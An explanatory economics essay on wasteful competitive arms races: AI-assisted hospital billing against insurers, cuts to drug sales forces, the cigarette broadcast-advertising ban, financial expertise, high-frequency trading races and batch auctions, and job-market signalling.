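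Hospitals want to restrict what insurers can do. In a March letter to the head of the Medicare agency, AHA (2026) asked for curbs on automatic downcoding, disclosure of insurers' use of AI, and review of refusals by independent doctors. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to limit downcoding by AI. Such limits would protect hospitals that bill honestly, but if they stopped insurers from challenging doubtful charges, they would also remove the kind of scrutiny that made Medicare's audits effective.

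The participants in PHTI's workshop generally favoured changing prices. In the short term, insurers could pay less for level 4 and level 5 visits at practices where these visits have suddenly become more common. Later, they could recalculate how much to pay for each category of care now that AI records patients' conditions more fully. Lower prices would offset higher billing without a dispute over every patient, though a uniform cut would again hurt hospitals that don't use AI.

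A more precise remedy would be for insurers to stop paying extra for diagnoses that don't change the patient's care. If mild anaemia no longer raised the price of a birth from $10,000 to $12,000, the hospital would have no reason to search for it and the insurer no reason to contest it. Wennberg and colleagues want insurers to tie payment to clinical measurements and to treatment, but both have drawbacks. If the higher price depended on a transfusion, hospitals would have a reason to give more of them. If it depended on a blood test, software would find every patient whose result qualified, and the insurer would have to lower the price again to keep its total spending the same.

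## Drug sales forces and cigarette advertising: what happened when rivals cut back

Hospitals and insurers are still adding to the tools they use against each other, but rivals in two other industries have cut back. US drug companies shed about a third of their sales representatives after 2005, and in 1971 a new law took cigarette commercials off American television and radio. If promotion only offsets rivals' promotion, total sales in each industry should have stayed about the same after the cuts.

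### How the drug companies' sales forces grew

Drug companies send representatives to doctors' offices to recommend their products and leave free samples, a practice the industry calls *detailing*. Mizik and Jacobson (2004), in *Are Physicians “Easy Marks”?*, report that a typical visit lasts two to five minutes and that the number of representatives almost doubled in about five years, while the number of doctors stayed the same.

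The counts below come from Pharmaceutical Executive for the 1990s, Pink Sheet's *Retooling The Sales Force Remains A Work In Progress* for 2005 and 2009, and BioPharma Dive for later years. The first two cover only the 30 largest companies, so they understate the industry's total.

| | US sales representatives |
|---|---|
| Early 1996 (30 companies) | 38,550 |
| March 1998 (30 companies) | 53,965 |
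| 2005 | 101,818 |
| Third quarter of 2009 | 81,780 |
| 2012 | 66,000 |
| 2016 | 71,000 |

New drugs accounted for only a third of the growth in drug sales forces in the late 1990s. Companies were also rehiring after cuts earlier in the decade, when they had expected health insurers to take over many decisions about drugs from doctors.

Executives described what followed as an arms race. In early 2005 Jean-Pierre Garnier, the head of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), told investors that his company could have managed with a smaller sales force. According to MM&M's *GSK would cut sales force if Pfizer takes the lead*, he said GSK kept so many representatives only because "the competition is trying to increase their noise level". He added that if Pfizer, which had 38,000 representatives worldwide, cut its sales force, GSK would do the same and put the money into research.

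Garnier was less cooperative in private. The Independent's *Business Analysis* reports that he had been telling investors GSK would not immediately follow Pfizer's cuts, because it stood to gain while Pfizer's lead in representatives was smaller. He called this a "third mover advantage". The standard contest model supports his reasoning. In the earlier example of two divisions with four analysts each, if one division cuts to three, the other does best to keep all four, and its expected gain rises from $400,000 to $514,000.

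### Why the companies cut back

Wyeth was the first to cut, shrinking the sales force that visited primary care doctors by 15 percent in 2005. A spokesman later said that sales had not suffered. In November 2006, Pfizer announced that it would cut 2,200 US representatives, a fifth of the total. Associated Press' *Pfizer cuts could trigger same in other drug leaders* reports that rivals had been reluctant to shrink their own sales forces while facing Pfizer's. Jami Rubin, a Morgan Stanley analyst, thought Pfizer had started the arms race and was now ending it. She told Palmer (2006), in *Prescription for profits*, that this was "a huge relief to everybody else in the industry".

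None of the leading companies that spoke to O'Reilly (2006) for *Will industry follow Pfizer lead on drug rep cuts?* planned to follow Pfizer in cutting sales representatives, and Novartis was about to add 1,000 because it expected several new drugs. But two years later, Cutting Edge Information's *Pharmaceutical Companies Cut More Than 6,000 Sales Jobs* (2008) listed cuts of 1,800 at GSK, 1,500 at Wyeth, 1,200 at Merck and 550 at Novartis.

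The companies had a strong reason to make these cuts even without a truce. When a patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap generic copies, and the original company gains much less from promoting the drug. Pfizer was losing drugs that had brought in about $14 billion a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pfizer to cut 10,000 positions* (2007), and an analyst thought that generics threatened 41 percent of its sales between 2010 and 2012. In the standard contest model, rivals spend a fixed share of the prize, so they all spend less when the prize shrinks, even if none trusts the others. An analyst at SDI, which counted representatives, told MM&M that generics were reducing their numbers more than anything else.

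Doctors also became harder to reach. The share who were readily accessible to sales representatives fell from as much as 80 percent in 2008 to 44 percent in 2016. BioPharma Dive reports that the usual visit shrank from six minutes to three between 2012 and about 2017. Some doctors were too busy, and many hospitals restricted visits. Companies replaced some visits with websites and video calls.

They were also spending more on advertising to patients, which rose from $2.6 billion in 2002 to $4.2 billion in 2005. In a 2005 survey that O'Reilly cites, nearly a quarter of adults had asked a doctor about a drug they had seen advertised, and more than half of those said they got the prescription. A company that cuts its sales force may therefore still be competing in another way.

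The work changed too. At the peak, many representatives tried to persuade doctors to prescribe Crestor instead of Lipitor, or the reverse, although the two cholesterol drugs were very similar. Such promotion is close to pure business stealing. Later, more representatives worked on drugs for rare diseases. These diseases often have only one treatment, so there is no rival representative to offset, and doctors may need help recognising which patients should have it. This shift may help explain why the total number of representatives stopped falling. It was still about 70,000 in the first half of 2017, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce.

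### What one more visit sells

Mizik and Jacobson measured the effect of visits with unusually good data: 24 months of an American manufacturer's records on 74,075 doctors. The records covered each doctor's new prescriptions for three of the manufacturer's drugs, and the visits and samples the doctor had received. Representatives visit doctors who already prescribe a lot, so a simple comparison between doctors would exaggerate the effect of visits. Mizik and Jacobson instead tracked changes in each doctor's prescribing over the six months after a visit, and added the later prescriptions that came from habit.

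| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the market | 3 years | 11 years | 6 months |
| New prescriptions from one more visit | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Free samples needed for one new prescription | 6 | 26 | 73 |

Suppose a visit costs $150, the company earns $60 each time a patient collects the drug, and every new prescription leads to two or three refills. An extra visit then brings in about $330 for drug A, $67 for drug B and $32 for drug C. These prices are invented, but Mizik and Jacobson also concluded that visits probably made money for drug A and lost money for the other two.

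This complicates the arms-race explanation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that cuts back alone loses. But if the extra visits for drugs B and C cost more than they earned, the manufacturer could have made more money by cutting them, whatever its rivals did. It may not have known this. Mizik and Jacobson quote an executive who said that nobody was sure the visits worked and "everyone is afraid to stop". Wyeth's experience fits this explanation, although a company spokesman is unlikely to call recent layoffs a mistake.

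The estimates also leave out rivals' visits, because the manufacturer had no record of them. Mizik and Jacobson used rivals' prescriptions as a substitute, and they checked data on ulcer drugs, where monthly changes in one brand's visits were almost unrelated to changes in its competitors'. This makes it more likely that they measured the effect of a visit correctly, but it doesn't show how many prescriptions would have disappeared if every company had stopped visiting at the same time.

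The figures also do not show where the additional prescriptions came from. Some doctors may have switched from a similar brand, which leaves patients no better or worse off. Others may have switched from a cheaper generic that was just as good, or learned about a drug that suited their patients better.

### What happened when hospitals restricted all visits

Between 2006 and 2012, 19 hospitals attached to medical schools adopted rules limiting sales representatives from every drug company. Some restricted only gifts, while the strictest barred representatives from areas where doctors treat patients and punished violations. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors in the same five states, using 16.1 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug. The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the study, summarises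 it in *Prescribing patterns change following direct marketing restrictions* (2017).

Before the rules, promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3 percent within their class. Afterwards it fell by 1.67 percentage points, or 8.7 percent, while the average share of unpromoted drugs rose by 0.84 points. These are averages over many drugs, so the loss and the gain need not match. Prescribing by the comparison doctors hardly changed.

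The centres chose their own rules, so their doctors may already have been turning against the drug companies. But the centres acted at different times. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres with strict rules and at only one of the eight with milder ones. A general change of mood would not easily explain that pattern.

When all the companies were shut out at once, the promoted drugs lost share, so the visits had not only cancelled each other out. Representatives had also won some prescriptions from drugs that had no representatives. Over 95 percent of these unpromoted drugs were generics, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017). Pennsylvania once tried to counter the companies' influence by sending its own employees to persuade doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs, but gave up because the visits were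 expensive and their effect didn't last.

Market shares can't show whether promotion makes doctors prescribe more in total. There is better evidence for painkillers. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review, includes eight studies of prescribing volume. Seven found that doctors with payments or other contacts from the industry prescribed more, and the eighth found that opioid prescribing fell at academic medical centres with restrictive rules. The seven probably overstate the effect, because companies tend to seek out heavy prescribers, but all eight together suggest that promotion creates some new demand, which is hardly a benefit when the drugs are opioids.

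The best argument for representatives is that they spread news of better drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a 2021 review, found that doctors took up new medicines less often and more slowly where rules limited their contact with the industry. Slower uptake is a loss when the new drug is better than the old one and a saving when it is only more expensive. The review's finding covers both cases. Doctors disagree about how much they learn from representatives. One who avoids them told O'Reilly that they rarely have anything new to tell him and that he relies on independent databases instead.

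### The ban on cigarette commercials

The US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which took effect on January 2, 1971, applied to the whole industry at once, whereas a hospital that restricts visits from drug sales representatives affects only its own doctors. Before the ban, cigarette companies spent about 70 percent of their advertising money on television and radio.

Total cigarette advertising fell from about $315 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. The companies had been spending over $215 million a year on the outlet they lost, but within a year they had moved about 70 percent of that money to newspapers, magazines, billboards and other media. In *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, Qi (2011) found that total spending passed its old level within five years. The 2013 journal version attributes 74 percent of the recovery to how competition among the companies developed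 over time and 26 percent to learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media.

By 1996 cigarette companies were spending $5.1 billion a year on marketing, more than three times as much as in 1970 after inflation, but selling fewer cigarettes. About two thirds of this went to payments to retailers, coupons and similar offers. Much of that is effectively a price cut, which transfers money to shops and smokers rather than using up labor. The Federal Trade Commission (2023) reports that marketing spending rose again in 2021 while sales fell.

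Smoking didn't fall when the commercials stopped. One analyst put the increase in sales for 1971 at 2.3 percent, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, though he thought it was partly due to growth in the 20 to 40 age group, who smoked most. The increase fits the idea that commercials moved smokers between brands without creating new ones, but there are other possible explanations. Anti-smoking announcements left the air at the same time, as a 1979 article from the Cato Institute points out, and if they had been working, their absence could have offset a fall in smoking caused by the end of the commercials. The companies had also moved most of the money elsewhere, and people who were already addicted would have kept buying cigarettes for a while anyway.

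### Whether the companies gained

Researchers disagree about whether the advertising ban raised the cigarette industry's profits. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) cites two studies that found the industry gained, by Eckard and by Mitchell and Mulherin, and two that found no improvement in the companies' share prices, by Johnson and colleagues and by Lamdin. Share prices respond to many things at once, and investors may have expected the ban before Congress passed it.

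Iwasaki and Tremblay looked for waste instead. They used figures for 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest combination of labour, materials, equipment and advertising that could have supported each year's sales, then compared its cost with what the companies spent.

| Period | Share of costs the industry could have avoided |
|---|---|
| 1963–1970, before the ban | 20% |
| 1971–1986 | 10% |
| 1987–1998 | 23% |
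| 1999–2002, after a legal settlement restricted marketing further | 5% |

They estimated that the efficient amount of television and radio advertising for the industry was zero. They took this to suggest that the companies had been in a prisoner's dilemma and that the ban ended it. However, the method compares the years before 1971 with later years in which sales held up without commercials. If sales held up partly because the anti-smoking announcements had gone, the comparison will overstate how wasteful the commercials were.

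The table also shows that the benefit wore off. By the 1990s the companies were competing heavily through promotions and discounts, and the estimated waste was higher than before the ban, though some of it was money that smokers saved. The improvement after 1998 is based on only four years, and the companies may have cut costs in those years because they had to make large payments to the states.

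A ban can also change how hard companies compete on price. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the TV ban reduced competition. Bihari and Seldon (2006), who studied 1952 to 1984, found the opposite: it reduced the companies' market power, meaning their ability to charge above cost. Lower market power is still compatible with higher profits, because a company that saves on commercials can earn more even if it lowers its prices a little. It might have to lower them if it can't use commercials to make similar cigarettes seem different.

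### Bans that protect established brands

Advertising is one of the few ways a new company can tell customers it exists, so a ban may help well-known companies. Doraszelski and Markovich (2007), in *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage*, show in a model that restricting or banning advertising can weaken competition. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found this effect in Quebec, which bans advertising aimed at children. Older, better-known cereals had a larger market share there, at the expense of newer ones.

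The evidence on cigarettes is more mixed. Iwasaki and Tremblay note that the industry's concentration, or how much a few companies dominate sales, stayed stable over the four decades they studied. New products could still succeed when existing companies launched them. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less grew from under 4 percent of the market in 1971 to 56 percent ten years later, with most of the industry's advertising devoted to them. In simulations by Tan (2006), advertising restrictions reduce smoking in the long run, but mainly because they change how concentrated the market is.

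Cigarette companies' competing ads had also given smokers information that the industry as a whole would have preferred to keep quiet. A former Federal Trade Commission economist argued in a 1986 Cato Institute article that, when the rules were looser, companies attacked each other's brands with blunt claims about health. Smaller companies used these claims to take customers from larger ones. The claims damaged the whole industry, which is one reason its leaders might have welcomed a truce that the public might not have wanted.

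### Why the rivals could not simply agree

A company can cut its advertising or sales force on its own. But if GSK and Pfizer had agreed on how many representatives each would keep, they would have risked prosecution under US competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to limit competition. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such an agreement saved wasted salaries or protected the companies from having to win customers. It could easily do both, and companies that meet to discuss advertising can also discuss prices.

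A draft of the national settlement that tobacco companies negotiated in the late 1990s would have exempted them from competition law so that they could work together on its goals, including less marketing to young people. Critics thought a narrow exemption might be justified, but warned that this one was broad enough to let the companies raise prices by more than the settlement would cost them.

A law avoids the need for such an agreement. It applies to every company, including any that would have refused to sign, and the government enforces it, whereas no court will enforce a secret pact. This may be why the cigarette companies did not vigorously oppose the ban, but they also had other reasons to accept it. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the Senate committee's bill also prevented the Federal Trade Commission from acting on newspaper and magazine advertisements until the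 middle of 1972. That left the companies free to move their advertising money to print.

Customers can have the same effect as a law when a hospital bans all drug representatives, because no company loses ground to a rival and the companies don't have to discuss anything. Sweden applied the idea nationwide by forbidding visits without the health authority's permission. In 2002 the drug companies' trade association adopted more modest rules on gifts, which bar companies from paying for a doctor's spouse to come to dinner. The rules limit how representatives behave, but each company can still hire as many as it likes.

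### How much of the promotion cancelled out

Measuring cancellation requires comparing the sales a company would lose if it alone stopped promoting with the sales it would lose if all its rivals stopped too. If it would lose 20 percent of its sales in the first case and 2 percent in the second, nine tenths of the effect of its promotion cancels out.

At the average number of visits in Mizik and Jacobson's data, the manufacturer's own visits accounted for about 20 percent of new prescriptions for drug A, 7 percent for drug B and 12 percent for drug C, assuming that every visit had the same effect as the last. When the hospitals that Larkin and colleagues studied restricted visits from all companies together, the promoted drugs lost 8.7 percent of their market share. If rival visits mostly cancelled out, that loss should have been much smaller than the three percentages for individual manufacturers.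 The comparison is rough and can't show exactly how much cancelled out, because the studies cover different drugs, doctors and years, and many of the hospitals restricted visits only partly. But it counts against the view that the visits did little except offset each other. A good part of their effect seems to have been to sell branded drugs in place of generics, which can waste money even when no rival company sends representatives.

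The evidence on cigarettes covers only what happened when every company stopped. Sales held up, perhaps because the companies' advertising had been cancelling out, but addiction and the loss of the anti-smoking announcements could also explain it. Iwasaki and Tremblay call their test indirect. A direct test would require one company to advertise more while the others kept to the level that was best for them all, and companies in an advertising race don't keep to that level.

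## Financial experts and the race for trading speed

When two banks trade a bond, a better price for one is a worse price for the other. Both may still pay experts to work out what the bond is worth. Glode, Green and Lowery (2012), in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*, use a model to explain why banks would hire them even if they added nothing to the economy, and how their expertise can stop trade altogether in a crisis. Trading firms also compete to react to news a few millionths of a second before anyone else, and economists have measured this race.

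### Why a bank hires experts whose advice it doesn't use

Suppose a bond is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. One bank owns it, and another has a customer who will pay $5 more than it is worth, so a trade would gain the two banks $5 in total. The buying bank makes one offer, which the selling bank can accept or refuse. If neither bank knows the bond's value, the buying bank offers the average, $100. The selling bank accepts, and the buying bank keeps the whole $5.

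Now suppose the seller has experts who pick the correct value 60 percent of the time. When they favour the higher value, the bond is worth $102 on average, and when they favour the lower one, it is worth $98. The seller would refuse an offer of $100 whenever its experts favoured the higher value. The buyer does better by offering $102, which the seller will accept in either case, and keeping the remaining $3. The seller earns an extra $2 without acting on its experts' opinion, because the buyer raises the offer to avoid a refusal.

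A bank doesn't know in advance whether it will be the buyer or the seller. If both are equally likely, and the experts cost 50 cents per trade, a bank's average gain from a trade is:

| | Other bank has no experts | Other bank has experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has no experts | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Bank has experts | $3.00 | $2.00 |

Each bank gains 50 cents by hiring, whatever the other does, but when both hire, each ends up 50 cents worse off than if neither had. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in New Jersey's pay disputes. In general, a bank's average gain before it pays its experts is

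G/2 + R(e₁ − e₂)/2

where G is the joint gain from the trade ($5 here), R is the gap between the two possible values ($20), and e₁ and e₂ are how far its own experts and the other bank's experts do better than a coin toss (0.1 for experts who are right 60 percent of the time). If the two banks' experts are equally good, the second term is zero.

A bank can also have too much expertise. If the seller's experts were right 65 percent of the time, the buyer would have to offer $103 to be sure of a deal and would keep only $2. It would instead offer $97, which the seller would accept half the time, for an average gain of $2.50. The seller would then gain nothing from its experts. In this example, the buyer switches to the lower offer once the experts' accuracy exceeds 62.5 percent. If expertise is cheap enough, every bank in the model hires up to that limit.

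### How expertise can stop trade

The limit falls when values become more uncertain. Suppose the bond might now be worth $80 or $120, and the seller's experts are still right 60 percent of the time. To be sure of a deal, the buyer would have to pay $104, leaving it a gain of only $1, so it offers $96 instead. The seller refuses half the time, and each refusal loses the $5 gain the banks could have shared. These experts can therefore prevent a trade that would benefit both sides, whereas New Jersey's lawyers cost their clients only their fees.

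Banks in the model foresee this and hire the experts anyway, as long as turmoil is rare enough. In Glode and colleagues' numerical example, banks hire up to the limit for calm markets even if they expect volatility to be 10 percent higher about 5 percent of the time, or 50 percent higher about 15 percent of the time. A bank that hired fewer experts would trade more easily in a crisis but get worse prices the rest of the time.

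Glode and colleagues argue that too much expertise could help explain the 2008 financial crisis, even though the banks with the most experts were as surprised as anyone. In their model, experts also know less about values when uncertainty rises, but others still fear that the experts know more than they do.

### What supports the model

Glode and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that expertise has no social value. They accept that real experts help clients spread risk and match buyers with sellers, and that better information can guide investment. When they add income from other services to the model, banks hire at least as many experts as before. If that income rises fast enough with expertise, banks exceed the limit, and trade fails half the time even in calm markets. The model also leaves out reputation. A bank known for fair dealing would have less need for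 experts as a deterrent, but a bank might also refuse good offers to become known as a tough bargainer.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Banks dismiss many of their experts after a crisis, even though uncertain markets would seem to require more of them. This fits the model, in which too much expertise drives away trading partners. But banks also lose money and customers in a crisis, which would lead to layoffs even if the model were wrong. A better test would compare banks that entered a crisis with different numbers of experts and see whose trading partners withdrew first.

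*Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) extends the idea to pay. In its model, a financial firm can employ someone as a banker, who helps create gains from trade, or as a trader, who helps the firm get a larger share of them. A trader the firm doesn't hire may go to work for a firm it trades with. Firms therefore bid for traders partly to keep them from working for the other side, and traders earn more than bankers. Bankers also become less valuable as the other side hires more traders, because their firm keeps less of what they create.

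In the 2012 model, if AI tools made expertise cheaper, banks that had stopped below the limit because experts were expensive would buy more of it, which would make trade more fragile. Banks already at the limit would keep the same level of expertise and pay less for it. In the standard contest, by contrast, rivals would spend as much as before.

### How the fastest trader profits from an old price

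Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in several ways. They can trade futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) in Chicago, or they can use the stock exchanges to buy shares in a fund that owns stock in those companies. The prices of the futures and the fund should move together. Firms called *market makers* continually offer to buy and sell, and they earn the *spread*, the difference between their buying and selling prices.

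Suppose a market maker offers shares in the fund at $500.02. The futures price in Chicago then jumps, and each share is now worth $500.10. Until the market maker cancels its offer, anyone can buy a share for 8 cents less than it is worth. Other firms' computers race to take the old offer, while the market maker's computer races to cancel it. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even if all of them react at the same instant. If nine equally fast firms are competing with the market maker, one of them will beat it nine times out of ten. Economists call taking outdated offers in this way *latency arbitrage*, latency being the delay before a computer's message takes effect. To cover its losses, the market maker charges all its customers a wider spread.

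Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this pair of investments in a 2015 paper. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed the same. Faster trading did not increase the profit because the size of the price gap depends on how far the price in Chicago has moved, and speed only determines who profits from it. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit available from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

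*Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) describes a similar pattern in trading after official economic news. Prices adjusted within five milliseconds, and fast traders earned about $19,000 per announcement trading the fund and $50,000 trading the futures. These profits did not grow as trading became faster.

### How much the races cost investors

Measuring all such races is hard because ordinary market data record only the winners, not the firms that tried to take an old offer and arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem with London Stock Exchange records that Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to firms that had failed to trade or cancel.

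The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same stock at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one and won because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

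Races made up 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money based on the share price a second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. An investor who buys £10,000 of shares therefore pays roughly 50 pence. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary savers need not worry about this, but it matters to large investors. They estimate that ending the races would cut what investors pay market makers by 17 percent.

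The sums at stake in Britain were about £60 million a year. Extending the estimate to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion. The range is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The global figure is based on the assumption that other markets work like London's, and it excludes bonds, currencies and futures.

Firms may spend more or less than the $5 billion prize to win it. If six equal firms competed for it as in the standard contest, together they would spend five sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. Firms spend the money on microwave links between cities, undersea cables, rooftop space next to exchanges and, perhaps most importantly, skilled staff. In 2021 traders were also planning satellite links between continents. If a firm's engineers spend a year making it 10 microseconds faster and its rivals do the same, the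 same firms will probably win the same races.

### Does faster trading help investors?

Investors pay much less to trade than they did when people shouted orders on a trading floor, as defenders of fast trading point out. Aquilina and colleagues agree that computers brought the cost down, but most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors could therefore keep most of the benefit of automation without the present race.

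Speed can also help market makers. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts two sets of theories about fast trading. Jovanovic and Menkveld argued that a market maker who can change a price quickly runs less risk of trading at an outdated price, and is therefore more willing to trade. Biais, Foucault and Moinas, like Budish and colleagues, emphasised the investment that firms waste on trying to be faster than one another.

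The evidence suggests that the effect of speed on trading costs depends on who becomes faster. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, cite three earlier studies of the effective spread, which measures what investors pay to trade. It fell by 2 percent in Sweden when market makers could place better equipment next to the exchange's computers, which helped them protect their offers from being taken when out of date. It fell by 10 percent in Japan after the exchange upgraded its system. In the United States, however, it fell by 2.6 percent when rain disrupted microwave links and slowed the firms that use them to take out-of-date offers.

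Fast trading also makes prices reflect news sooner. This can be valuable if it shortens the delay by minutes or hours, but it is hard to see who benefits when prices adjust in 7 milliseconds instead of 97. Companies take far longer than that to decide whether to build a factory. An investor who trades in those 90 milliseconds may get a fairer price, but the other party to the trade gets a worse one.

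### How batch auctions would work

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time and then match them all at once at a single price. In these *frequent batch auctions*, an order gets no priority for arriving earlier than others in the same interval. With one auction a second, being 10 microseconds faster would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening.

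The market maker in the example would normally have time to withdraw its offer at $500.02. If it was too slow, several firms that had seen the news would bid for the shares in the same auction. None could win by arriving first, so they would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards $500.10. The market maker would then receive most of the 8 cents it now loses.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) sets out several drawbacks of frequent batch auctions. Traders can't see firm offers before an auction and must wait to find out whether they have traded. If buyers want more shares at the auction price than sellers offer, the exchange needs a rule for dividing the shares among them. Dividing them in proportion to order size would encourage traders to ask for more than they want. Citadel Securities is a market maker and has an interest in how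 exchanges work.

### What happened when Taiwan gave up auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange traded through repeated auctions all day until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this made the market work better overall. But computers can react thousands of times in five seconds, so the finding doesn't show that even shorter intervals or continuous trading would be better.

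On March 23, 2020, the exchange switched to continuous trading. The exchange expected this to make trading more efficient and wanted to show investors more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020). It was also the only major market still holding auctions throughout the day. The switch is the best available test of auctions against continuous trading, but it came just as the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere, so researchers have to compare Taiwan with another market. Two such comparisons gave very different results.

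| Change after the switch | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Similar South Korean stocks | Hong Kong's exchange |
| Cost of trading | Effective spread up 5.1% | Investors saved NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

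Indriawan and colleagues matched each of Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with a South Korean one and left out the most turbulent months, February to April 2020. Prices more often moved against market makers just after a trade, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts, and the cost of this rose by 36.4 percent. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 10.9 percent, perhaps because they could sell unwanted shares without waiting for the next auction. Trading the busiest stocks became more expensive, but the cost of trading the least active third did not change. Prices were no more accurate on most measures.

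The evidence that market makers' losses rose is stronger than the evidence that investors paid more. Before the switch, these losses averaged 4.66 basis points and the rest of the spread averaged 17.73. A 36.4 percent rise in the losses adds 1.7 basis points and a 10.9 percent fall in the rest subtracts 1.9, so trading should have become very slightly cheaper. Indriawan and colleagues instead estimated that it became 5.1 percent more expensive. They estimated each change separately, which may explain the mismatch, but the net effect on investors remains in doubt.

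Citadel Securities' comparison has more serious problems. It compares the year before the switch with the year after, a period that includes the worst of the pandemic, and it uses whole markets instead of matched stocks. It also subtracts one percentage from another where it should compare ratios. Volume rose by 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong, so Taiwan's relative gain was about 8 percent, not 15. That is close to Indriawan and colleagues' 5.8 percent. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility only from 18 percent to about 16, so the two studies' volatility results still conflict. They also measured volatility differently, one over two minutes and the other over a whole day. The savings figure is the least reliable, because Citadel Securities had no quoted spreads for the auction period and used short-term volatility instead.

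The two results for shares on offer can both be true, because one covers only the best prices and the other covers the best five. But neither study isolates the effect of the auctions. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced new types of order on the same day, including orders to trade immediately at the market price. Before then, every order had to include a price.

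Findings on much shorter auctions are also mixed. Zhang and Ibikunle found in a 2023 paper, summarised in HackerNoon's *The Fatal Flaw in High Frequency Trading No One's Talking About*, that auctions lasting less than a second reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders but widened spreads and made prices less accurate. If that holds elsewhere, market makers protected from fast rivals may not pass the benefit on to investors. The economist Ravi Jagannathan found that one auction a minute would make crashes in stock prices less severe. He thinks exchanges should run careful experiments to learn why auctions haven't caught on, since academic research may be missing something.

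### Speed bumps, and why exchanges keep the race going

A smaller change is a *speed bump*, which delays some or all messages coming into the exchange by a tiny amount. If the exchange delays every message equally, they arrive in the same order and the fastest firm still wins. IEX, an American exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain orders without delay when the wider market moves, so a fast trader can't trade against them at an old price.

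Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would take an offer, which gives the market maker time to cancel it. This would prevent many losses to fast traders, but it would also let market makers back out of ordinary trades. For example, a pension fund might buy shares on one exchange and find that the offers it was about to accept on another had disappeared. In 2020 the US securities regulator rejected such a delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange because Cboe had not shown that it was fair to delay traders who take offers but not market makers. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what to do about fast trading.

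Exchanges have little reason to end the race. They earn fees on trading volume, and races account for more than a fifth of the volume in London's largest stocks. They also sell firms faster data and space near their computers. In Taiwan, volume rose after batch auctions ended, even though Indriawan and colleagues think higher costs may have driven some ordinary investors away. Cboe received permission in 2021 to hold batch auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

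## Long hours in law firms and AI-written job applications

Faster trading mainly decides which firm takes a given profit. People who compete for jobs and promotions also try to outdo each other, but their effort can show an employer who is better at the work. Michael Spence analyzed the economics of such signals in 1973. Young lawyers in large firms signal by working such long hours that many would accept lower pay to work less. Freelancers used to signal by writing careful applications, but with AI these now take almost no effort to write.

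### How a signal separates able workers from the rest

Suppose half of all applicants are able and produce 200 each, the other half produce 100 each, and employers can't tell them apart. Competition for workers makes employers pay everyone the average, 150. Suppose applicants can also take a difficult course that teaches nothing useful for the job. For an able applicant, the time and effort of passing is equivalent to losing 40 in pay. For the others it is equivalent to losing 120, because they have to study much longer. Employers offer 200 to anyone who has passed and 100 to anyone who hasn't.

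| | Income after taking the course | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicant | 200 − 40 = 160 | 100 |
| Other applicant | 200 − 120 = 80 | 100 |

Only able workers take the course, so employers' offers match what each group produces. The course works as a signal because it costs able workers less than it costs the others. If it cost everyone 40, everyone would take it, and employers couldn't use it to tell the groups apart.

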